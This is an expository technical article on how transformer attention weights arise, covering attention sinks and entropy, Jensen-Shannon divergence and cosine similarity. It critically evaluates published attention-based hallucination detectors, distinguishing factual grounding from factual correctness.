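# Attention Patterns and Factual Grounding in Transformers: What Entropy, Jensen-Shannon Divergence and Cosine Similarity Measure

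## Attention weights and what it means for an answer to be grounded

A transformer is the type of neural network behind most large language models. It splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each layer represents each token as a list of numbers called its hidden state. Attention moves information between tokens. At each position, the network computes a set of weights over the tokens available to that position, then combines information from those tokens in proportion to the weights. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer for machine translation.

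Attention weights are easy to extract and plot, and they look like a record of which parts of the input the model used. Some researchers therefore use them to judge whether an answer is grounded in the text a user supplied, although others dispute that attention explains a model's answers at all. Before measuring anything, we need to establish how the weights arise and what it means for an answer to be grounded in a text.

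### From queries and keys to an attention distribution

Each layer contains several heads, which are separate attention units working in parallel. The original transformer had eight per layer. A head multiplies the hidden state of every token by three learned matrices and so obtains three vectors per token: a query, a key and a value. To decide how much position t should take from token j, the head multiplies the query of t with the key of j entry by entry, adds up the products, and divides by √dₖ, where dₖ is the number of entries in a key. Call the result the score sₜⱼ. The softmax function then turns the scores into weights:

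aₜⱼ = exp(sₜⱼ) / [exp(sₜ₁) + exp(sₜ₂) + … + exp(sₜₜ)]

The exponential makes every weight positive, and the division makes the weights sum to 1. The weights of one head at one position form an attention distribution. Stacking these distributions, one row per position, gives the head's attention map.

The sum in the denominator stops at t because a language model that generates text from left to right must not use later tokens. Otherwise it could copy the next token during training instead of learning to predict it. The head adds a causal mask to the scores, 0 for visible tokens and −∞ for later ones, so later tokens get zero weight because exp(−∞) = 0. In matrix form, the whole operation is softmax(QKᵀ/√dₖ + M)V, where M is the mask and Q, K and V are the stacked queries, keys and values. Dividing by √dₖ keeps the scores from growing with dₖ. If the entries of a query and a key are independent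 with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance dₖ. With large scores, the softmax would put nearly all the weight on one token, and the gradients would be too small for training to work well.

The attention weights determine only how much each position contributes to the head's output. The content comes from the value vectors, and the output at position t is their weighted sum, aₜ₁v₁ + aₜ₂v₂ + … + aₜₜvₜ. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theory of deep learning, compares this to a memory in which the weights select addresses and the output averages what is stored there.

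The short passage and question "The bridge opened in 1932. When did it open?" make 12 tokens, counting each word, number and punctuation mark as one token and adding the marker that models usually place at the start of a text. The last row, at the question mark, is the one that matters, because the model predicts the first token of its answer from there. The scores and value lengths below are invented, but the arithmetic is the same as in a real head.

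| Token | Score | exp(score) | Weight | Length of value vector | Weight × length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| start marker | 4 | 54.6 | 0.588 | 0.1 | 0.059 |
| 1932 | 3 | 20.1 | 0.216 | 2 | 0.433 |
| opened | 2 | 7.4 | 0.080 | 1 | 0.080 |
| bridge | 1 | 2.7 | 0.029 | 1 | 0.029 |
| each of the other eight | 0 | 1.0 | 0.011 | 1 | 0.011 |

The exponentials add up to 92.8, and dividing each by that total gives the weights. The start marker gets most of the weight, but "1932" contributes about seven times as much to the head's output because the start marker's value vector is so short. An attention map contains only the weight column, so it doesn't show this difference.

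Adding the same number to every score leaves the softmax weights unchanged, so the weights measure each token's relevance only relative to the other visible tokens. A head for which all 12 tokens are highly relevant can therefore produce exactly the same distribution as a head for which none is relevant.

### Attention sinks

The heavy weight on the start marker in the table imitates what trained models do. *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* (Xiao, Tian and colleagues, 2023) introduced the term "attention sink" for tokens, usually the first few, that receive a large share of attention despite meaning very little. When Meta's Llama-2-13B read a book and kept only the latest 1,024 tokens in memory, its perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, rose to 5,158. Keeping the first four tokens along with the latest 1,020 brought it down to 5.40. Replacing those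 first four tokens with line breaks gave 5.60, which showed that their meaning mattered little.

Their explanation is that a head's attention weights must sum to one, so the weight has to go somewhere even when no token is useful, and the first tokens can take it because every later position can attend to them. Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, found that in Llama-3-8B the first token also has an unusually short value vector, so weight placed there adds little to the output. When they trained models of up to 1 billion parameters with sigmoid instead of softmax and no normalization, no sinks appeared.

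*Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (Ran-Milo, 2026) proves that softmax transformers need an attention sink to solve one artificial task. The model must output the average of the preceding tokens when a trigger token appears, and zero everywhere else. Because the weights sum to 1 even away from the trigger, the model can output zero only by putting the weight on a token with an empty value vector or by shrinking the value vectors of ordinary tokens to nothing. It cannot shrink them, because it needs their content at the trigger. A one-layer model with vanishing error therefore puts nearly all the weight on the start marker at every non-trigger position. For deeper models, the theorem guarantees only that at least one layer has a sink at some position. A variant of attention without the sum-to-one rule solves the same task with no weight on the start marker.

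Real heads can behave similarly. Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, describe a head in Google's Gemma 7B that activates when the previous token is an apostrophe and otherwise attends to the start marker, which has the shortest value vector. They argue that attending to the start marker is useful because it slows the mixing of information across many layers and keeps tokens distinguishable.

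In *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that the first token received 46.7% of attention, averaged over the layers of their baseline model, and 83% in one layer. Adding a learned gate to each head's output, which lets the head pass on almost nothing, cut the average to 4.8%. In Llama 3.1 405B, Barbero and colleagues found that the start marker received almost 80% of attention in a typical prompt. That leaves about a fifth of the attention at most for a supplied passage, so a small share for the passage isn't evidence that the model ignored it.

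In *Attention Sink in Transformers*, a survey of more than 200 studies, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2026) count a token as a sink only if the attention it receives does not match the information it carries. A date that answers the question may receive as much attention as a sink because it is informative, so heavy attention alone does not make a token a sink.

Some recent models change the standard softmax formula. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), each attention head in those models has a learned extra term in the softmax denominator, which allows it to attend to no token at all. If such a term replaced the start marker in the table above, the weights on the remaining tokens would sum to only 0.41. Computing entropy from that row would then require either rescaling the weights or counting the missing 0.59 as a separate entry, and the two methods give different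 results. Other architectures drop softmax in most of their layers. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (Rizwan, Abdus Salam and Uddin, 2026) reports that 69 of the 93 layers in Kimi K3 use linear attention, which keeps a running summary of the text and yields no attention distribution to analyse.

### What attention agreement can refer to

Attention agreement is similarity between two attention distributions. Studies use the idea for three comparisons, which measure different things.

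Two heads of one model can be compared directly at the same position in the same text, because they distribute their weight over the same tokens. High agreement means that the heads put their weight on the same tokens. Xiao and colleagues found that in Llama-2-7B, the heads in every layer above the bottom two attend heavily to the initial token. Two heads that each put 80% of their weight on that token overlap by at least 80%, however the rest is distributed.

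A comparison between models keeps the text fixed and changes the model. Both models must split the text into the same tokens, and the researcher must choose which heads to compare, because head 5 in one model need not correspond to head 5 in another. Gu and colleagues give some indication of how similar related models are, though they compared sink rates rather than whole distributions. A sink rate is the share of heads whose average weight on the first token exceeds a threshold, which they set at 0.3. It was 92.5% for the base version of Llama-2-7B and 92.9% for the chat-tuned version.

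A comparison **between inputs** keeps the model fixed and changes the text, for instance from a passage with the right date to one with a wrong date. The positions in the two texts have to line up. When Gu and colleagues fed models random sequences of tokens, which assert nothing, the sink rate fell only from 99.0% to 91.2% in Llama-3-8B, but from 97.5% to 75.2% in Mistral-7B. Repeating a single token eliminated the sink in both models, so the pattern depends on the input, but not on whether the input states any facts.

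A high value on one of these comparisons implies nothing about the others. For example, a head that always attends to the previous token will have the same attention pattern on any two texts of equal length, but that pattern will be very different from that of a neighbouring head that attends to the start marker.

### Supported is not the same as true

Factual grounding is the support that a statement has in the text supplied to the model. Factual correctness is whether the statement is true, whatever the text says. Suppose the bridge in the example is the Sydney Harbour Bridge, which did open in 1932. Every combination of the two properties can then occur:

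| | True | False |
|---|---|---|
| **Supported** | The passage gives 1932 and the model answers 1932. | The passage misprints the year as 1923 and the model answers 1923. |
| **Unsupported** | The passage gives no year and the model answers 1932. | The passage gives no year and the model answers 1935. |

The term "hallucination" does not distinguish between these cases. Alansari and Luqman (2025), in *Large Language Models Hallucination*, define it as fluent content that is inaccurate or unsupported by external evidence, which includes every cell except the top left. They also separate factuality hallucinations, which conflict with real-world facts, from faithfulness hallucinations, which depart from the input. The faithfulness group is broader than a lack of grounding, since it includes ignored instructions and faulty arithmetic. They note that an unsupported addition can be accurate, as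 when a model correctly names the author of *Pride and Prejudice* and adds that she finished the manuscript in 1797, a detail missing from the reference text.

Support is also a relation between a statement and a text, so it doesn't depend on how the model arrived at the statement. A model that learned the date in training may answer "1932" without using the passage, and the passage still supports the answer. Attention could at best indicate that the model used the passage, which doesn't establish that the passage supports the answer or that the answer is true.

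A detector built for one property can therefore fail on the other. A model that copies the date may produce almost the same attention map whether the passage has the right year or the misprint, so knowing that a head attended to the date doesn't show whether the answer is true. A detector developed on general-knowledge questions was not developed to tell supported answers from unsupported ones, because its prompts contained no passage.

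### Probes, AUROC and the limits of access

Many detectors are probes, small classifiers that researchers train on a model's internal values to predict a label. In *Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, for example, Binkowski, Adamczewski and Kajdanowicz (2026) feed numbers from attention maps into a logistic regression, which weights and adds them to estimate the probability of a hallucination. If a probe succeeds, the numbers correlate with the label, but the correlation may be due to answer length or question type. Binkowski and colleagues describe hallucinations as incorrect or unsupported, but they use a judge model to label each response by comparing it with a reference answer, even on a reading-comprehension dataset where a passage is available. This tests whether the response is correct according to the reference, but does not separately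 test whether it is supported.

The usual score for a detector is AUROC, the chance that the detector ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. AUROC doesn't require choosing a cut-off for flagging a case, but it does depend on which cases count as positive.

In a hypothetical set of 100 answers, 60 are supported and true, 10 are supported and false, 15 are unsupported and true, and 15 are unsupported and false. A detector that flags exactly the 30 unsupported answers has an AUROC of 1 for detecting lack of support. For detecting false answers, its AUROC drops to 0.70 (counting ties as half), because it flags 15 of the 25 false answers and 15 of the 75 true ones. If the passages were less reliable, so that 35 of the 70 supported answers were true and 35 false, the same detector's AUROC for detecting false answers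 would be 0.5. Its performance on truth depends on the accuracy of the passages, so a benchmark with accurate source texts will hide the difference between detecting unsupported answers and detecting false ones.

All of this requires access to a model's internals. Commercial services generally return text, sometimes with token probabilities, but not attention weights. Nearly all the evidence therefore comes from open-weight models, whose developers publish the parameters, and most of those models have fewer than 10 billion parameters. Binkowski and colleagues used four models with 3 to 12 billion parameters. The measurement on Llama 3.1 405B is a rare exception to this size range.

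Attention is still hard to study in practice when a model's parameters are public. The larger gpt-oss model has about 117 billion parameters and 36 layers of 64 heads. Half of those layers attend only to a window of 128 tokens, so a zero attention weight on a passage outside the window results from the design and doesn't show that the passage is irrelevant. The other half can attend to all the preceding text, and for a text of 10,000 tokens their maps contain about 58 billion attention weights. At that length, researchers usually have to select heads, layers or positions, and their findings may not hold for the rest of the model.

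## Entropy: how spread out attention is

An attention distribution over a long text contains hundreds or thousands of weights, so researchers who use it as a signal usually reduce it to one number, often its entropy. Entropy is low when a few tokens receive nearly all the weight and high when many tokens receive similar amounts. Several of the studies below interpret low entropy as attention concentrated on evidence for the model's answer, and high entropy as a sign that the model has no such evidence.

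### Definition and distance from uniform attention

For a distribution that gives weight pⱼ to token j, the entropy is

H(p) = −Σ pⱼ log pⱼ

where the sum runs over the T visible tokens and a token with zero weight contributes nothing. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. If one token has all the weight, the entropy is 0. If every token has weight 1/T, the T terms add up to log T, which is the maximum.

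The exponential of the entropy is the number of equally weighted tokens that would give the same entropy. In the 12-token bridge example, attention has an entropy of 1.34 nats. Since exp(1.34) is about 3.8, the attention is about as spread out as equal attention to four tokens.

Some studies use the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence from uniform attention instead. The KL divergence of p from another distribution q is Σ pⱼ log(pⱼ/qⱼ). For the uniform distribution u, every qⱼ is 1/T, so

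D(p‖u) = Σ pⱼ log(T · pⱼ) = log T · Σ pⱼ + Σ pⱼ log pⱼ = log T − H(p)

The last step uses the fact that the weights sum to 1. The divergence from u is always finite because u gives every token some weight, and KL divergence is infinite only when q gives zero weight to a token with nonzero weight in p. The divergence from u ranges from 0, for uniform attention, to log T, for attention to a single token. In the bridge example it is 1.15 nats.

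Entropy and divergence from uniform contain the same information with opposite signs only when the number of tokens, T, is fixed, because log T changes with text length.

### Length, tokenization and sinks

Suppose a head puts half its weight on one token and spreads the other half evenly over the rest. Its entropy is log 2 + ½ log(T − 1), which depends on the length of the text:

| | T = 100 | T = 1,000 |
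|---|---|---|
| Entropy | 2.99 | 4.15 |
| KL divergence from uniform | 1.61 | 2.76 |
| Entropy divided by log T | 0.65 | 0.60 |

The head follows the same rule in both texts, yet its attention in the longer text is more diffuse as measured by entropy and more concentrated as measured by KL divergence from uniform. Raw entropy therefore tends to grow when a user adds context, even if the added text has no bearing on the answer. The usual correction is to divide entropy by log T, which scales it to between 0 and 1. This reduces the effect of length but doesn't remove it. Here the normalized entropy falls as the text gets longer, approaching 0.5, the share of the weight that the head spreads evenly.

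The text length T also grows by one with each token the model writes. With a prompt of 30 tokens, log T rises from 3.40 to 4.09 over the next 30 tokens. A head that puts all its weight on the start marker has zero entropy throughout, so its divergence from uniform is log T, which depends only on text length.

Entropy also doesn't depend on which token receives the weight. For example, a 100-token passage might say that a bridge opened in 1932 and a tunnel in 1923, followed by a question about the bridge. A head that puts 0.9 on "1932" and spreads the remaining 0.1 evenly over the other 99 tokens has an entropy of 0.78 nats. If it puts 0.9 on "1923" instead, the entropy is the same, because the sum contains the same terms in a different order. Dividing by log T doesn't help, and neither does any other correction that uses only the list of weights, because telling the two cases apart requires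 knowing which token holds the relevant fact.

Conversely, attention to the same fact can produce different entropies. If the tokenizer splits the year into "19" and "32" and each half receives 0.45 of the attention, the entropy rises from 0.78 to 1.41.

A second common correction is to remove attention sinks and rescale the remaining weights so that they sum to 1. If the sink has weight s, the full entropy splits into two parts:

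H = [−s log s − (1 − s) log(1 − s)] + (1 − s) · H(rest)

The bracket depends only on the size of the sink, and the factor (1 − s) shrinks the contribution of everything else. With 1,000 tokens and the remaining attention spread evenly, lowering the sink from 0.8 to 0.7 raises the entropy from 1.88 to 2.68, a large change even though the pattern over the other 999 tokens is the same. Removing the sink and rescaling the rest eliminates this effect but can exaggerate trivial attention. A head with 0.99 on the start marker and 0.01 on one word of the passage then has an entropy of 0, the same as a head with all its attention on that word.

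*Segmentation-Based Attention Entropy* (Song, Luo and colleagues, 2026) addresses similar problems in vision-language models, which take images as well as text. These models divide an image into patches and treat each patch as a token, so attention to a large object is spread over many tokens and has high entropy even when the model attends to nothing else. Song and colleagues use a separate program to label the content of each patch, add up the attention for each label, and compute the entropy over the labels, divided by the log of the number of labels. They then multiply one minus this value by the total attention to the image, so that a head with little attention to the image cannot get a high score just because that attention is concentrated on a few labels.

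On 1,000 images, the score separated real from invented objects with an AUROC of 0.766 for LLaVA-1.5-7B and 0.757 for the 13B version. The best competing method reached 0.749 and 0.747. Because the score combines entropy with the amount of attention, these results don't show how much entropy contributes.

### The high scores on HaluEval-QA

The strongest result for raw entropy in text models comes from *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (Aiersilan, 2026). Aiersilan tested three quantized models, which store their parameters at reduced precision (here 4 bits), on up to 400 items from each of four datasets. Instead of writing its own answer, each model read a prompt followed by an answer from the dataset, either true or false. Aiersilan computed the entropy of the attention distribution at the answer's last token, averaged it over the heads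 of a layer, and treated higher entropy as a sign of hallucination.

The study recorded attention in the first, middle and last layers and reported the best AUROC of the three:

| Dataset | Evidence passage | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval-QA | yes | 0.941 | 0.902 | 0.866 |
| TruthfulQA | no | 0.603 | 0.581 | 0.489 |
| FEVER | no | 0.686 | 0.580 | 0.609 |
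| Synthetic facts | no | 0.639 | 0.774 | 0.683 |

On HaluEval-QA, the first layer gave the best result for all three models, but it was never the best on the other datasets. Aiersilan attributes this to attention concentrating on the relevant tokens when the passage supports the answer, which can't happen in datasets without a passage.

That explanation is hard to reconcile with how the first layer works. No earlier attention has moved information between tokens, so each token's hidden state is the vector the model stores for that token. The score between the last answer token and a passage token depends on which tokens they are and how far apart they are. Other tokens affect the attention weight only through the softmax denominator.

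If a passage says "The bridge opened in 1932 and the tunnel in 1923", then "1923" is the wrong answer to a question about when the bridge opened, but swapping the two years in the passage makes it right. The last answer token stays the same, and the passage contains the same tokens, with each year moved by five positions. First-layer attention scores don't reflect which year belongs to the bridge, so any difference in entropy comes only from the changed distances between the years and the answer token. First-layer entropy can therefore predict whether a passage supports an answer only where support happens to coincide with surface properties of the text.

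One such property is whether the answer repeats a word from the passage, because heads that match identical tokens can then concentrate their attention on the earlier occurrence. This would help distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones on a dataset where only the correct answers come from the passage. It would also make a wrong answer look supported if it repeated a word from the passage, as "1923" does in the example.

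The last token may also differ between the two groups. ChatGPT generated HaluEval's hallucinated answers, so they may differ from the correct ones in style as well as in truth. If the correct answer is "1932" and the hallucinated one is "The bridge opened in 1923.", the detector compares the attention of a number with the attention of a full stop. Aiersilan reports no control for the final token or answer length and no comparison of the two groups' answer lengths, and does not divide the entropy by log T.

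Answer length probably isn't the whole explanation. Ten extra tokens after a 150-token prompt raise log T by only 0.06, and each prompt appears once with a correct answer and once with a hallucinated one, so differences in passage length affect both groups equally. A difference in final tokens seems more likely to matter, and another of Aiersilan's measurements is consistent with this. For Mistral and Qwen on HaluEval-QA, the gap between the average hidden states of true and false answers, relative to the spread within each group, was largest before the first attention layer, where the hidden state contains only the identity of the last token. Aiersilan attributes these early peaks to token identity rather than truthfulness.

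The comparison between datasets doesn't isolate the effect of the passage either, because HaluEval-QA differs from the others both in supplying evidence and in how its false answers were produced. In the synthetic dataset, each true statement has a false counterpart that differs in only one meaningful token, such as "Paris" and "Berlin" after "The capital of France is". Entropy did much worse on these closely matched statements, but they also came without a passage. A cleaner test would keep the HaluEval-QA answers and replace each passage with an unrelated one of the same length. If the AUROC stayed near 0.9, the signal could not be support from the passage. Ending every answer with the same token would test the other explanation.

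Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *What are Models Thinking about?*, also found higher attention entropy for hallucinated output on HaluEval. The difference was smaller on CNNDM, a set of news articles with summaries. A summary depends entirely on the article, so if entropy measured grounding, the difference should be clear there too. Their HaluEval result agrees with Aiersilan's but only weakly confirms it, because a difference in style between HaluEval's correct and hallucinated answers could affect both studies.

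A variant of the AggTruth detector computes entropy over the passage tokens alone, which excludes attention to the question and the answer. This entropy still doesn't depend on which passage tokens receive the weight.

### Divergence from uniform, one head at a time

Averaging over heads can hide a signal if, when the answer is wrong, attention becomes more focused in some heads and less focused in others. *Detecting Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Internal Attention Divergence Signals* (Van Dijk, 2026) keeps the heads separate. For each head, the method computes the KL divergence from uniform attention at every generated token and averages it over the answer, which gives one number per head. A logistic regression then uses these numbers to predict whether the answer is correct. Its L1 penalty, which is proportional to the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients, pushes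 most coefficients to exactly zero and so selects a small set of heads.

Unlike in Aiersilan's study, the models wrote their own answers. The AUROC for predicting correct answers was:

| Dataset | Task | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen3-4B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | multiple choice, answered with one letter | 0.906 | 0.906 | 0.891 |
| TriviaQA | general knowledge, no passage | 0.835 | 0.846 | 0.835 |
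| HotpotQA | questions about a supplied text | 0.804 | 0.796 | 0.778 |
| GSM8K | mathematics problems | 0.767 | 0.945 | 0.789 |

These are good scores for one pass through the model. On HotpotQA with Mistral-7B, the best competing method van Dijk lists scored 0.71, although the figures for the competing methods come from another paper's experiments. On TriviaQA with Llama, a probe on hidden states scored slightly higher, at 0.850.

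Van Dijk labelled answers by comparing them with reference answers, so all four scores concern correctness rather than support. Of the four datasets, only HotpotQA supplies a text to answer from, and the method does worse on it than on either factual dataset without one. In Aiersilan's results, the dataset with a passage had by far the highest scores. The two studies differ too much to compare directly, but van Dijk's scores show that divergence from uniform can predict correctness when there is no passage to attend to.

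Van Dijk tested how well individual surface features predict whether Llama's TriviaQA answers are correct. Answer length had an AUROC of 0.36, with correct answers as the positive class. A value below 0.5 means that longer answers were more often wrong, and preferring shorter answers would give 0.64. The AUROC was 0.44 for prompt length, 0.48 for the number of digits, and 0.54 for whether the answer ended in punctuation. Van Dijk concludes that none of these features explains the main result.

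Length alone can't produce an AUROC of 0.835, but it may contribute, because log T is part of every number the probe receives. For a head that always attends to the start marker, that number depends almost entirely on log T. Testing each surface feature separately doesn't show how much attention adds once length is known. Measuring that would require training one probe on length alone and another on length plus divergence, or comparing answers of the same length. The published checks cover one model and one dataset, and leave out GSM8K, where answers could run to 256 tokens instead of 32.

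This concern applies to hallucination detectors generally. In *The Illusion of Progress*, Janiak, Binkowski and colleagues found that simple rules based on response length can rival complex detection methods. They also found that several established detectors' scores fell by up to 45.9% when the labels came from methods closer to human judgement instead of from word overlap with a reference. Van Dijk labels a TriviaQA output correct only if it contains an accepted answer as a string, so a correct answer in unexpected wording counts as wrong.

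In a separate test on TriviaQA with Llama, van Dijk trained the probe on attention from different parts of the text. The AUROC was 0.871 with attention during the answer, 0.767 with attention during the prompt, and 0.822 with both. The prompt-only score is the most informative about grounding, because attention recorded before the model starts its answer can't measure whether anything supports that answer. Even so, the prompt-only probe's margin over guessing was about 70% of the answer-only probe's.

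Van Dijk suggests that some of the uncertainty lies in the prompt, for example because it is ambiguous or lacks context. The prompt-only probe could also be detecting the topic or type of question. Questions about obscure people are harder than questions about capital cities, and the words in the question may be enough to tell them apart. Either way, the probe predicts which questions the model will get wrong without access to the answer.

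**Which heads matter.** No head was selected for all four datasets, and no combination of layer and head number was selected in all three models. The second result is not very informative, because head numbers don't correspond across models. The first is more informative because it compares datasets within one model, but the L1 penalty weakens it. When several heads carry nearly the same information, the penalty tends to keep one and drop the others, and small changes in the data can change which one it keeps.

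An ablation confirms that the information is redundant. The full probe had an AUROC of 0.858 in this experiment, and removing the 50 heads with the largest coefficients before retraining raised it to 0.872. Removing all the middle layers lowered it to 0.844. Van Dijk found no head that works as a universal hallucination detector, and did not test whether a probe trained on one dataset works on another.

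Extremely concentrated attention was more common in wrong answers than in right ones. This goes against the study's starting idea that reliable knowledge produces concentrated attention and uncertainty produces diffuse or misdirected attention. For each answer, van Dijk took the 90th, 95th and 99th percentiles of the divergence values, which describe the answer's most concentrated attention. Wrong answers had higher values at all three, and the gap was largest at the 99th.

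Van Dijk accounts for this with a second hypothesis, that hallucinations come from misplaced confidence, in which a head concentrates on misleading tokens. That is possible, but divergence from uniform doesn't show which tokens a head attends to, so it can't distinguish misleading tokens from helpful ones. If both diffuse and concentrated attention can indicate a wrong answer, the theory no longer predicts whether attention will be more or less concentrated when the answer is wrong. The probe can work without that prediction because it can give one head a positive coefficient and another a negative one.

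Length could explain part of the heavier tail. Wrong answers on TriviaQA tended to be longer, and longer answers allow more extreme values because the largest possible divergence is log T. The useful information also seems to be in the whole answer rather than in a few extreme values. The AUROC dropped from 0.858 to 0.795 when van Dijk used the maximum divergence over the answer instead of the average.

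The paper also reports that the signal is concentrated on factual words, because 73% of the words in the top 1% of divergence values were named entities. But named entities were 67% of all the words in that analysis (961 of 1,445), so they were only slightly overrepresented. The top 1% is also only about 15 words, too few to establish a difference that small.

### Tiny gaps in vision-language models

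Researchers who study vision-language models also commonly assume that hallucination goes with diffuse attention. In *Tracing and Mitigating Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs via Dynamic Attention Localization*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had two such models, MiniGPT-4 and Shikra, describe 500 images. They compared attention to the image when the model named a real object and when it named an invented one. In MiniGPT-4, the average entropy was lower for real objects in every layer. In some layers of Shikra, it was higher for real objects, so treating high entropy as a warning sign would be wrong in those layers.

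The differences were also so small that Yang and colleagues multiplied them by 1,000 to make them visible in a chart. For individual heads, the differences appeared only beyond the fifth decimal place. Differences this small can be statistically significant if there are enough words, but still be too small to classify a single word reliably.

The calculation may have shrunk these gaps. Yang and colleagues describe applying a softmax to the attention matrices before computing entropy. If those matrices already contained attention weights, the second softmax would make almost any distribution look uniform. In the earlier example with 100 tokens and half the weight on one of them, the entropy is 2.99. After another softmax it is 4.603, within 0.002 of the maximum of 4.605. Gaps of a few thousandths would then reflect the normalization more than how the model attends to images.

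Yang and colleagues had more success when they took the highest attention each image patch receives from any head in a layer, and computed the entropy of those values over the patches. They used this entropy to find layers that need correction, but chose heads within those layers by total attention to the image. When they also used each head's entropy to choose heads, the method modified the wrong ones and the model malfunctioned.

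### Replacing uniform attention in shallow layers

All of the detection results above are correlations, but an intervention can test whether diffuse attention contributes to errors. Luo, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *ART*, observed that many heads in the shallow layers of language models spread their attention evenly over the entire sequence, so their entropy is close to log T. They argue that this causes hallucinations because the model fails to focus on the relevant information. While the model is running, their Attention Replacement Technique replaces these uniform patterns with local attention, which favours nearby tokens. It requires no additional training, and they report fewer hallucinations in several models.

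This is evidence that attention patterns in shallow layers affect the accuracy of answers, but the replacement both lowers the entropy and moves attention to nearby tokens, which aren't necessarily relevant. If a passage is 500 tokens before the answer, a head with local attention at the answer's position gives it less weight than a head with uniform attention would. An improvement in that situation can't come from the modified head attending directly to the evidence.

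Local attention could also help by combining neighbouring tokens within the passage, such as the two halves of a split year or a name and the verb after it, which would make the fact easier for later layers to retrieve. Uniform heads may also contribute little except an average of the whole text. *ART* concludes that uniform attention is redundant and local attention important, which fits both explanations. One could test whether lower entropy itself helps by replacing the uniform patterns with attention that is as concentrated as local attention but falls on randomly chosen tokens. If hallucinations decreased only with local attention, the benefit would come from the attention's location rather than its concentration.

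## Jensen-Shannon divergence and cosine similarity: comparing two attention distributions

Entropy describes a single attention distribution and has the same value whichever tokens receive the weight. Measures that compare two distributions match the weights token by token, so they depend on where the weight falls. Researchers usually use Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD), which increases as the distributions differ more, or cosine similarity, which increases as they become more alike. The AggTruth detector has variants based on each.

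Jensen-Shannon divergence and cosine similarity can both be misleading. Two distributions may look similar only because they have the same attention sink, or different because two heads attended to different mentions of the same fact.

### The midpoint and the divergence

KL divergence is awkward for comparing two attention distributions P and Q. D(P‖Q) generally differs from D(Q‖P), and it is infinite if a token has positive weight in P but zero weight in Q, which can happen because of masks, limited attention windows or rounding. KL divergence can also change a lot when one negligible weight replaces another. A token with weight 0.1 in P adds 1.6 to D(P‖Q) if its weight in Q is 10⁻⁸, and 6.7 if its weight in Q is 10⁻³⁰.

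JSD, which Jianhua Lin described in 1991 in *Divergence Measures Based on the Shannon Entropy*, compares each distribution with their midpoint M = (P + Q)/2 instead:

JSD(P, Q) = ½ D(P‖M) + ½ D(Q‖M)

Each token's weight in the midpoint is at least half its weight in P, so the ratio pⱼ/mⱼ is at most 2 and its logarithm is at most ln 2. The same holds for Q, so JSD is at most ln 2 (about 0.693 nats), or 1 bit with base-2 logarithms. It reaches that maximum only when no token has weight in both distributions, and it is 0 only when they are identical.

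Expanding the logarithms gives a second form, the entropy of the average minus the average entropy:

JSD(P, Q) = H(M) − ½ [H(P) + H(Q)]

Averaging two different distributions produces one that is more spread out than they are on average, and JSD measures the extra spread. The second form also works for more than two distributions, and its maximum for n distributions is log n, according to infomeasure's *Jensen–Shannon Divergence (JSD)*, a page of software documentation. For a layer with 32 heads, the maximum is 3.47 nats.

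The entropy of a layer's averaged attention equals the average entropy of its heads plus the JSD among them. If two heads each put all their weight on a different token, each head has an entropy of 0, but their average has an entropy of 0.693. An entropy detector that averages the heads before computing entropy therefore can't distinguish diffuse heads from focused heads that attend to different tokens.

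### The square root is a distance

JSD is not a metric because it violates the triangle inequality, which requires that a detour is never shorter than the direct route. Moving all the weight from one token to another gives a JSD of 0.693, but stopping halfway, with half the weight on each token, gives two steps of 0.216 that total only 0.432. With square roots, the direct route is 0.833 and the detour is 0.929. Endres and Schindelin (2003) proved in *A new metric for probability distributions* that the square root, now known as the Jensen-Shannon distance, is a metric. *Metrization of powers of the Jensen-Shannon divergence* (2023) notes that the triangle inequality can speed up similarity searches and k-means clustering, so the distance is the better choice for sorting hundreds of attention heads into groups.

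The difference also matters when researchers add up changes over time. In *Learning Dynamics of Attention*, Kim and Lee (2019) studied a model that answers questions about images in several reasoning steps. They computed the base-2 JSD between its attention to the question's words at successive steps and summed the results. The total was 2.06 for the original model and 1.62 for a version that shifts its attention continuously, which they interpret as a shorter path of reasoning. However, a jump from one word to another adds 1 bit to the total, while the same move in two equal stages adds only 0.62. A model with smoother attention can therefore get a lower total even if its attention moves between the same words. Summing the square roots of the JSDs would not lower the total in this way.

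The `jensenshannon` function in the Python library SciPy returns the distance rather than the divergence, so its maximum in natural-log units is 0.833. An output of 0.69 corresponds to a divergence of 0.476, well short of complete disagreement. When reported JSD values settle near 0.69, as in the case study that follows, it is worth checking whether they are distances or divergences. The function also rescales inputs that don't sum to 1. If it is given only the weights on a passage, it compares how two heads divide their attention within the passage and ignores how much attention each gives the passage as a whole.

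### Cosine similarity and the largest weights

Cosine similarity treats the two lists of weights as vectors and measures the angle between them:

cos(P, Q) = Σ pⱼqⱼ / (√Σ pⱼ² · √Σ qⱼ²)

Attention weights are never negative, so the cosine similarity of two attention distributions lies between 0 and 1. It is 1 when the distributions are identical and 0 when no token has weight in both, which is also when JSD reaches its maximum.

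Between those extremes, the two measures can differ greatly because the cosine formula multiplies each token's weights in the two distributions. When both distributions give one token nine times as much weight as another, the first token contributes 81 times as much to the numerator. In the 12-token bridge example, the start marker has 59% of the weight but 86% of the sum of squares. Any distribution with a similarly heavy start marker will have a high cosine with this one, almost regardless of how it weights the other tokens.

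JSD is more sensitive than cosine similarity to tokens with little attention. For two similar distributions, it is approximately Σ (pⱼ − qⱼ)²/(8mⱼ), a scaled form of the chi-squared distance, which Endres and Schindelin relate to their metric. Dividing by mⱼ makes a change from 0.01 to 0.03 contribute about 40 times as much as a change from 0.80 to 0.82.

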